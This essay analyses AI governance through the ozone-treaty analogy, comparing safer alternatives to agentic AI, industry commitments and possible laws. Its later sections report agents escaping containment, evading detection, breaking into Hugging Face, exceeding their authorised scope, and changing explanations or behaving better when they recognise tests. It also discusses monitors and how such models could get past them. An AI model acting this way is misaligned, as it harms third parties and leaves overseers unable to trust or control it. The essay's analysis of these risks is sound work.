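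A limit on compute would also apply equally to every kind of system. A weather model and an agent trained to break into computers would count the same if their training used the same number of operations. A CFC treaty written this way would have limited the total tonnes of refrigerant of any kind, and a manufacturer would have gained nothing by changing to HFC-134a. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for frontier compute, with lower costs for companies that invest in evaluation, security and safeguards. This would partly reward safer products, but the discount would be for investment, and someone would still have to decide how much less dangerous a given investment makes a system.

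Governments could instead ban particular behaviours. The OECD site's article says that a limit must be precise enough to test, and it compares two candidates. "Autonomous self-replication", in which a system copies or improves itself without human approval, involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system that gathers more computing power may only be carrying out a user's harmless request. Even a clear ban only separates what is allowed from what is prohibited, whereas CFC negotiators needed to compare how much ozone each chemical depleted. HCFC-22 and CFC-12 both deplete ozone, so under a yes-or-no test the treaty could not have let HCFC-22 replace CFC-12 during the transition.

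The same gap makes it hard to say when a limit could end. Finke wants the conditions for relaxing a treaty to track the actual risk and to be unambiguous, but finds that these aims generally conflict. He also expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose. One option he considers is a council of experts that estimates the likelihood of catastrophe over, say, 25 years. This would measure harm, but it would depend on judgment, and governments that weighed unemployment or military risk differently could reject it. He calls the question of how to tell that the risk has fallen far enough "an open problem".

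A single number may not be enough to measure the risks of advanced AI. Ozone depletion potential (ODP) did not measure warming, which needed a separate scale. AI would probably need separate measures for loss of control and for each serious kind of misuse, and progress on one could come sooner than on the others.

### How writers on AI use the ozone treaty

Most people who cite the Montreal Protocol in arguments about AI use it to show that countries can cooperate. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal with more than 300 prominent signatories, lists it alongside the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as evidence that binding limits are possible, but does not mention substitutes. Baxter does not mention them either. The notes to *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, incorrectly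 state that 198 countries drafted the agreement in 1987. Most of those countries joined later, so the error obscures how money and trade restrictions helped make the treaty universal.

Scher is more careful and warns his audience not to treat AI as a routine case. He notes that the CFC market was worth about $10 billion, while the shares of the chip designer Nvidia were worth $4 trillion. Those figures measure different things, which he partly acknowledges by guessing that the AI industry is only about thirty times larger than the CFC market. His CFC figure also looks high if it means the chemicals alone, since a million tonnes at $1.50 a kilogram comes to $1.5 billion. The real gap is probably wider than he says. His list of differences between CFCs and AI omits the lack of a substitute for AI, though his remark about power and danger comes close to explaining it.

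Grey and Segerie credit the Montreal Protocol's success partly to identifiable alternative technologies. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the move from CFCs to safer HFCs, and their plan for AI similarly combines a ban on the dangerous product with a programme to develop a safer one. They do not show that the safer product exists even on paper, as HFC-134a did in 1987.

The sharpest objection to using the ozone problem as a guide to AI is a comment on a 2024 forum post by Dlal celebrating the Montreal Protocol's anniversary. The commenter called the ozone problem exceptionally easy because a few companies made CFCs and replacing them was simple. The reply was that a handful of companies in one country also make the leading AI models, so governments could pause them fairly easily. This addresses the number of producers but not whether AI has a substitute. The claim about one country is also less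 true than it was, since Finke estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. The objection is overstated too, because refrigeration had no ready substitute for CFCs in 1987.

Other uses of the treaty are narrower. Chin compares it with efforts to limit AI's environmental damage, and Finke examines how countries can leave it. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, lists the conditions that made the protocol possible as a question still to study. For substitutes, the comparison looks like this:

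| | HFC-134a in place of CFC-12 (ozone only) | A safer system in place of agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same job | Yes, in redesigned machines | Plausible for narrow tasks, doubtful for open-ended ones |
| Lacks the harmful property | Yes, it has no chlorine | Possible for loss of control, unlikely for misuse |
| Can be checked before sale | Yes, by formula and laboratory tests | Partly for abilities, not yet for goals |
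| Has a bearable cost | Yes, about $1.40 of gas per refrigerator | Unknown |
| Some users want the harm | No | Yes |
| Unit for writing a limit | ODP-tonnes | None agreed; compute measures quantity, not danger |

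## Proposed safer forms of AI and how far each could replace current systems

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI that might do the work of agentic AI with less danger. The table compares four of them and gives the stage each has reached: identified (on paper or in the laboratory), developed (working at scale), or competitive (bought even when no rule requires it).

| Candidate | How it would be safer | What buyers would lose | Stage in late 2026 |
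|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | Each system does a limited task, and people decide what to do with the result | Work done from start to finish without supervision | Competitive for some tasks, identified as a replacement for general agents |
| Non-agentic AI | It predicts and explains but pursues no goals | The ability to act | Identified |
| AI with formal guarantees | A proof or a calculated bound limits what it can do | Most open-ended work | Developed for small, well-defined systems, identified for general agents |
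| Current systems with better training and safeguards | Developers train them to behave well and block harmful actions | Little | Competitive as products, not shown to be safe enough |

### Narrow tools

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised the idea of "tool AI" in the early 2010s. In his definition, which Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool works out which action would best achieve an aim and shows the result to a person, while an agent works out the same thing and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes but doesn't drive the car.

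Someone could turn a good general AI tool into an agent by adding a short program that carries out its suggestions. A tool made for one task is harder to convert, because it has nothing useful to suggest outside that task.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, developed a fuller theory of limited systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed what he called comprehensive AI services as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service might translate one document using at most a minute of computing time and then stop, whereas an agent told to increase a company's profits has no such stopping point.

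Drexler thinks a large enough collection of services could be as general as any single system. Agents would still exist, but in a talk that Effective Altruism published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described them as useful but not central products. In a later update, he applied the theory to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and counted AI research among the services. That makes the theory more plausible as a forecast but less reassuring about safety, because harmless services that can do AI research could also help someone build a dangerous agent.

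*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes prohibiting AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go program AlphaGo (intelligent). Systems with two would be more useful but would need careful management. He compares the danger of tools to that of a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

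Protein-structure prediction shows how well a narrow tool can work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to find these shapes mainly by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which could take months or years. AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. DeepMind trained the second version on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had already worked out. In a 2020 competition, the organisers compared its predictions with newly determined structures that the entrants had not seen, and many of the predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free.

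AlphaFold takes no actions, and a laboratory can check its answers. Aguirre says that training it took only a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. A common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so AlphaFold would have needed about 2 × 10²⁰, which is one five-thousandth of the 10²⁴ ceiling that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested. Aguirre's ratio may be too low for later versions of AlphaFold, but even ten times as much computing would be far below the ceiling.

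Biologists adopted AlphaFold without being required to, so it is a competitive substitute, but mostly for laboratory work and older software. To develop a new drug, a company has to choose a target protein, design molecules that bind to it, order tests, read the results and try again. AlphaFold speeds up one of these steps. An agent that handled the whole process could use AlphaFold too, so better narrow tools also make agents more useful.

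Aguirre proposes combining tools to cover the missing steps. One might predict the protein's shape, another propose molecules and a third estimate their toxicity, while a chemist decides what to make. Each tool would fall well short of general intelligence, and people could follow what passes between the tools. He admits that such a system might take more engineering than a single large model.

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who said that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of strong growth without any larger ones. That is one economist's opinion, and Aguirre concedes that cures for some diseases would come later. He also admits that greatly increasing an AI's autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two, so a very general and intelligent tool may be hard to keep from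 becoming autonomous.

Narrow tools can still be dangerous if people misuse them. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules than other narrow tools, even if it only answered questions. But a narrow tool such as AlphaFold poses about as little risk of loss of control as any AI can, because it has no general ability to plan.

### Scientist AI

Narrow tools are safer partly because they are less general. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep the generality and remove the goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, so named because it would try to understand the world as an ideal scientist does, without trying to change it. Its world model would propose theories that explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions and attach a probability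 to each answer.

The proposal describes three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and design experiments, companies could use it to check what their AI agents are about to do, and AI researchers could use it to build more capable systems safely.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a more detailed design and a mathematical argument for its safety.

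A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, so it learns to imitate writers, including those who lie or want power. The proposed Scientist AI would learn from the same text, with statements recorded as claims people made. If a factory owner writes "the factory is safe", the data would record that the owner wrote this, with the date and source, and leave open whether it is true. The system would then estimate whether the factory is safe, treating the owner's statement as evidence.

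Suppose that 90% of factories are safe, and that owners call their factory safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(safe, given that the owner says so) = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 91%

The owner's statement barely changes the estimate, because owners say the same thing whether or not the factory is safe. Approval from an inspector who wrongly clears only 10% of unsafe factories would raise the estimate to about 99%. A system trained only to imitate would learn that people usually write that factories are safe.

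The second part of the design is a training rule the paper calls consequence invariance. Developers must never adjust the system based on what happened after people used its answers. Companies currently train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which rewards flattery as well as accuracy. Rewarding a forecaster for how its published election forecasts turned out could be worse, because published forecasts can change how people vote, and the system might learn to make its predictions come true. The rule also forbids developers from choosing between versions based on how well their predictions did after release.

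Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before anyone sees it. The system estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, and the guardrail compares the two as log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)). If the probability is 2% with the answer and 1% without it, the log-odds are −3.89 and −4.60, a difference of about 0.7. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. It would also withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million, because that also roughly doubles the odds. A strict threshold could therefore block many nearly harmless answers.

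### The safety argument and what LawZero has built

Even with this training, chance might produce a system that hides dangers from its users. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because serious harm would usually require many errors that all point the same way. They prove a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous system ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction that would be dangerous among candidate systems that score equally well in training. C is the most that training could multiply that fraction by accident. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the system underrates the danger on nine separate checks, and random errors cause it to do so 10% of the time on each check. Then R is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous system is at most one in a million.

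The inequality holds if the paper's assumptions do, but C and R may not be small. R is tiny in the example only because the nine errors are independent. If the training data leave out the fact that a chemical is poisonous, the system could get all nine checks wrong at once. The guarantee excludes honest mistakes of this kind, but someone could still be poisoned. The paper gives a reasonable argument that C should be small, since nothing in the training rewards harm, but no measurement. It also lists requirements for the data conversion without a finished method for carrying it out.

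The guarantee does not cover misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. The exclusion of agents matters more for replacing agentic AI. To send an email or fix a bug, Scientist AI would need additional software that acts on its predictions, and the proof does not establish that the combination is safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organization is researching agentic extensions.

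According to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models, and its managers had not decided what the final product would be. LawZero's research page describes the theory and some experiments on other organisations' models, but no trained Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027.

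Scientist AI is therefore an identified substitute. If it works, it could take over forecasting, hypothesis generation and much of the question answering that people now use chatbots for. The guardrail, which LawZero will probably finish first, would make agents safer to use rather than replace them, and so might increase the number in use.

### Why buyers prefer agents

LawZero says its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of predictions, but companies buy agents to get work done. Gwern argues that people will choose agents over tools.

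The simpler reason is speed. When one step of a process stays slow, speeding up the others helps less and less, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Gwern's example is a trading program in which a human supervisor accounts for half the delay. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast.

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, including one spent deciding whether to approve the result. A tool does the other nine hours of work and leaves that decision to the person, while an agent does the whole job, including the decision.

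| Speed of the AI compared with a person | Time with a tool | Time with an agent | Advantage of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 hours | 1 hour | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 hours | 6 minutes | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.01 hours | 36 seconds | 101 times |

The agent's advantage grows as AI gets faster, so a rule requiring human approval would make buyers give up more every year. The extra cost of HFC-134a, by contrast, fell over time.

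People may also become less useful as supervisors. In "advanced chess", human players worked with chess programs, and at first the pair was stronger than either alone. By Gwern's account, around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People's role has since shrunk mostly to preparing opening moves. But chess has clear rules and a clear winner. An agent's mistakes in running a company would be harder to spot, which gives a human supervisor more to contribute.

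Gwern's other reason is that the ability to act makes a system better at learning. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses of a drug that kills a cell. Choosing all the tests in advance would require testing nearly every dose to be certain of the answer. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, discard half the remaining doses after each test, and finish in about ten tests. Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because an agent can choose to only answer questions.

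Training may also make AI systems more agentic even if nobody asks for an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The page also says the leading companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it.

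Bengio and colleagues, who defend non-agentic systems, accept that choosing the next experiment is valuable but argue that a system can do this without having goals. A predictor can estimate how much each possible test would reduce its uncertainty, and the biologist can run the one that would reduce it most. This works well in the dose example, where the agent and the predictor would choose the same ten tests, but less well when the system has to make thousands of choices an hour.

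Gwern also uses "action" so broadly that it includes a neural network selecting which parts of a sentence to focus on, as most language models do. Such internal actions make a system more capable without giving it a way to send money or copy itself. His evidence shows that a system does better when it can direct its own computation, which is compatible with a ban on acting in the outside world. It is weaker evidence that the best systems must be free to act there.

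Amdahl's law can also reduce the advantage of agents over tools. Take a drug that needs one year of work on computers and nine years of laboratory studies and clinical trials. A tool that makes the computer work ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 9.1. An agent that makes it 1,000 times faster cuts it to about 9.0. The agent would be only about 1% faster overall, because patients take the same time to recover whichever system designed the drug. Keeping a person in charge may slow work very little in medicine and construction, but a great deal in trading, cyber defence and software.

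Drexler replies that agents can be useful without being the main source of progress. Most of a system's general knowledge might come from training to predict text, with agents built on top for the jobs that need them. But even if the abilities come from that training, people could still build the agents.

Gwern thinks the best tool will perform no better than the best agent, "probably worse, and possibly much worse", but he doesn't estimate the size of the gap. Measuring it would require giving the same model the same job with and without the freedom to act, then comparing quality and total time, including human supervision. The gap would probably vary so much between jobs that an average would mean little. His claim is most likely to hold for software and other work done entirely on computers, where companies are also pushing agents hardest.

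### Formal guarantees

Another way to make AI safer is to let agents act but set mathematical limits on what their actions can cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that world model, and produces a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

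For example, a neural network could decide when to run the compressor in a vaccine store, aiming to use as little electricity as possible.

- **Specification:** the temperature must stay between 2°C and 8°C.
- **World model:** with the compressor off, the store warms by between 0 and 0.1°C a minute. With it on, the store cools by between 0.1 and 0.3°C a minute.
- **Controls:** every five minutes a short program reads the thermometer. At 7°C or above it forces the compressor on, and at 4°C or below it forces it off. In between, the network decides.

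The verifier only needs to check the worst cases. If the store is just under 7°C and the network leaves the compressor off, the temperature rises by at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5°C before the next reading. If the store is just over 4°C and the network runs the compressor, the temperature falls by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5°C. A store that starts between 4°C and 7°C therefore stays between 2.5°C and 7.5°C, whatever the network does.

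Nobody had to understand the network to prove this, which is the approach's main attraction. The proof covers the short program around the network, so the network could be as opaque as any modern AI system. But the proof depends on the world model. If someone leaves the door open and the store warms by 0.5°C a minute, the guarantee no longer holds. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, but should cover every effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the danger where feasible. A more careful model would assume that the door might be open, and the program would then have to read the thermometer more often.

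An agent that runs a company's sales would be much harder to cover. Its world model would have to describe how customers, competitors and criminals respond, and its specification would have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case, and they compared the problem to writing laws that have no loopholes.

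Engineers have verified some useful systems, but these are small compared with advanced AI. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of a set of neural networks designed to keep drones from colliding, each with 300 artificial neurons. Later tools have handled much larger networks, but usually to answer a narrower question, such as whether small changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Engineers have also verified ordinary software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved in 2009 that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The largest AI models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can write a specification for most of what they do.

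Aguirre thinks AI could change this by writing the proofs. He says people can now verify quite short programs with simple properties, and he hopes better proof software will extend this to the programs that surround AI systems and eventually to the systems themselves. He has good reason to be hopeful about the verifier, because AI has improved quickly at writing proofs that a computer can check. But better proofs would not provide a world model of human behaviour or an agreed definition of harm.

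Formal guarantees are therefore a developed substitute where engineers know the physics and can state the requirement exactly, as with aircraft and some industrial equipment. The buyer gives up some flexibility and pays for the proof. For a general agent, guarantees are only an identified substitute. Engineers could still prove some properties of such an agent, for example that it cannot spend more than a set amount or that a person can always shut it down.

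### Safer versions of current systems

The leading AI companies mostly try to make the systems they already sell behave better. They train a model on people's judgments of its answers so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. They also use other programs to watch for dangerous actions, test agents on isolated computers, and limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. Customers can switch to the safer version with little or no change, so it would be a drop-in substitute.

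Aguirre wrote in 2025 that this training worked surprisingly well, although users could get around it with modest effort. He thought models were in a "sweet spot", able to understand what people want but not to plan elaborate deceptions. Events in 2026 suggest they are no longer in it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks nobody had asked for. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

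In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason, before acting, about written rules against deceiving its users. Across a wide range of tests, the share of cases in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that after training the model more often recognised that it was being tested, and that this explained part of the improvement.

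A rate of 0.4% may be low enough if other safeguards catch most of the remaining failures. If a monitoring program catches 95% of them, failures get through in 0.02% of tasks, or 200 in every million. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which they may not, because a system good enough at hiding to get past its training may also get past the monitor. Failures also stay rare only if agents fail separately from one another, and in the Hugging Face attack hundreds of agents failed together.

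Tests are also less informative if models can recognise them. In recent work that LawZero describes, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models during one sentence of a passage, then asked the models to identify the sentence. Several models could do so, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembled a technique that developers use only in training, so the researchers suggest that a model might learn to tell training from real use. The experiments do not show that any model uses this signal to behave differently.

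Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its most capable model, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent exceeds its authorised scope when it does things its users have not allowed, such as reading files or contacting computers without permission.

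OpenAI's tests found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company gave up a release that would probably have earned it money. This reflects well on its testing but poorly on its training, because OpenAI had spent years training its models to follow instructions and its latest one still failed at a basic requirement for a safe agent. The decision is hard to compare directly with the o3 experiment, which involved a different model and different tests, but it deserves more weight because it concerns a newer and more capable model that the company wanted to sell.

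Training and safeguards may still work even though one model was shelved, because chemical companies also dropped compounds that failed their tests, while others passed. But OpenAI would need to be confident that an agent that stays within its limits during a test will also do so when a customer uses it, and that confidence is hard to justify given the evidence that models can recognise tests.

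## Whether limits on AI would lead developers to build safer systems

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, HFC-134a had been identified as a substitute for CFCs but not yet developed. Scientist AI and formal guarantees for general agents are at the same stage today. Chemical companies developed HFC-134a because they expected limits on CFCs. For AI to follow the same path, companies would have to expect a limit, research alternatives because of it, and make them cheaper. Governments could then agree to a stricter limit.

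| Step | CFCs | Advanced AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A credible limit | A binding 50% cut, signed in 1987, with a review due in 1990 | EU and US state laws on testing and disclosure, voluntary promises, federal bills that Congress has not passed |
| Research on alternatives | Patents on substitutes more than doubled | More staff on safety, mostly for existing kinds of system |
| Lower costs | HFC-134a ended up at about twice the CFC price, against forecasts of three to eight times | No published figure for a safer general agent |
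| A stricter limit | A full phase-out, agreed in 1990 and brought forward in 1992 | Few binding limits on what companies may build, so little to tighten |

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a Responsible Scaling Policy that specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. The company had committed to pause if it lacked them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

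Anthropic argues in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The company therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

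Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply to models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will hold such a model back if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company, much as DuPont's 1975 pledge did.

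The change also affects outsiders who might invest in safer designs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. A company that made compressors for HFC-134a in 1989 could count on the treaty, because a government that wanted to leave had to wait four years. A start-up that builds a safer kind of AI has no comparable assurance that anyone will need it.

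In November 2026, Anthropic did more than its policy required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced voluntary measures and principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are still inadequate in January.

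Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a six-week delay gives up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic was still selling new models. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and had listed its shares on the stock market.

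Most of the new work improves the existing kind of system. Anthropic is protecting its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, improving its training data and fixing security holes. Mathur reports that the company also now assesses how safe and easy to monitor a major new algorithm is before using it in training. This could affect design more deeply, because it could rule out a more capable design whose reasoning nobody can follow.

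### What a binding rule might contain

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, lists a California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws require companies to describe and check what they do, but do little to restrict what companies may build.

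Congress could go further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although the White House may be unenthusiastic about any bill. The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks or that could destroy humanity or take control from it, and would require government approval for other advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill is still in committee.

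In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill that would have required risk assessments and shutdown capabilities (Jolyen, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). In September 2026, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. The proposed rules include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI may sincerely have changed its mind after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It also has a commercial reason to prefer one national rule to several state ones, as DuPont preferred a treaty to strict American rules.

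Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

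Amodei himself calls the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal, so a judge would probably have let the models involved stay in use unless the department persuaded the judge that the models were about to do something far worse. A company that expected this law would have good reason to test for extreme dangers, but little reason to abandon its present designs.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more. His principles would let regulators block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if it posed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted federal law to leave states free to be stricter in most areas, whereas the draft bill would override some state laws. Baker Botts describes the draft as early and private, so Anthropic may have revised its position. Chemical companies in 1988 could plan around a percentage cut and a deadline, while AI companies can expect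 some regulation, but it could be anything from an annual audit to a ban.

### Who would pay for safer AI

DuPont's customers had no reason of their own to pay more for HFC-134a, but AI buyers benefit directly from some kinds of safety. An agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete the wrong files is more useful to its owner, so companies can sell these kinds of safety without a law requiring them.

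OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, partly on its improved alignment. In one internal test of computer use, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, down from 18.8% for the previous model, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model sometimes changed its explanations when it recognised a test. Customers notice when an agent makes fewer mistakes, but they are much less likely to notice, or pay for, reasoning that inspectors can trust.

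Buyers also have little reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Suppose a million companies use AI agents, which together create a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, and the companies would share the cost equally. A safer agent costs $600 a year more, saves its owner $200 in ordinary mistakes and removes that owner's contribution to the risk. The owner would pay a net $400 a year and receive only a millionth of the benefit from the lower risk.

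| Yearly effect on one buyer | Only that buyer switches | All buyers switch |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price | −$600 | −$600 |
| Fewer ordinary mistakes | +$200 | +$200 |
| Lower risk of disaster | Less than 1 cent | +$1,000 |
| Total | −$400 | +$600 |

The buyers would all be better off if they all used the safer agent, but none of them would buy it alone. A rule that covered everyone would solve this problem, as the treaty did for refrigerator makers. Making the developer legally liable for the disaster would also help. But a $100 billion claim could bankrupt many developers, and Amodei thinks liability is insufficient without regulation.

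Amodei hopes competition will help make AI developers more responsible, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it applies best to practices job candidates can see. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits mention such practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

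Safety methods can also spread faster than refrigerants did. DuPont and ICI had to build chemical plants to make the new refrigerants, but a company can copy a published training method at little cost. That should make safer AI cheaper, but the company that invents a method may earn little from it unless it keeps the method secret, which would prevent rivals from using it to make their own systems safer.

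### Who gains when rules bind rivals

Leading AI companies might profit from regulation even without a safer product. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but that they "don't have huge moats" against competitors. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheaper and often Chinese. A September report by Mozilla estimated that they were just over four months behind the best closed American models.

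Compliance costs can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Audits and paperwork costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to avoid this by proposing rules that slow the leaders and favour smaller competitors. According to Quartz (2026), its June 2026 framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The smaller company in this example would be exempt unless its research spending passed that limit.

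The exemption answers the complaint about small companies, but it doesn't give AI companies the incentive that DuPont had, because none of them has a safer general agent that a rule would create a market for. A leading developer therefore gains most from rules that slow its rivals or reassure its customers, and would lose from a rule that kept it from selling its main product. Companies that sell narrow tools or formally verified systems would gain from such a rule, but they are much smaller and have less influence in Congress.

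### Chips as a trade measure

AI services cross borders as data, so import bans like the Montreal Protocol's would be harder to enforce on them. But advanced chips are physical, and few factories make them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes other researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

The United States already restricts chip sales to China. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and that America should not help it during those years. He now supports three bills that would tighten the controls or their enforcement. OpenAI also reportedly supports new restrictions.

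A country outside the ozone treaty could escape the import bans by showing that it met the limits on CFCs, but China cannot get unrestricted access to American chips by limiting its AI. So even if China valued that access more than developing AI without limits, the chip controls would not give it an incentive to accept limits.

| Rule on chip sales | Country limits its AI | Country does not | Better choice |
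|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | 8 | 13 | No limits |
| Never sell to this country | 0 | 5 | No limits |
| Sell only if it limits its AI | 8 | 5 | Limits |

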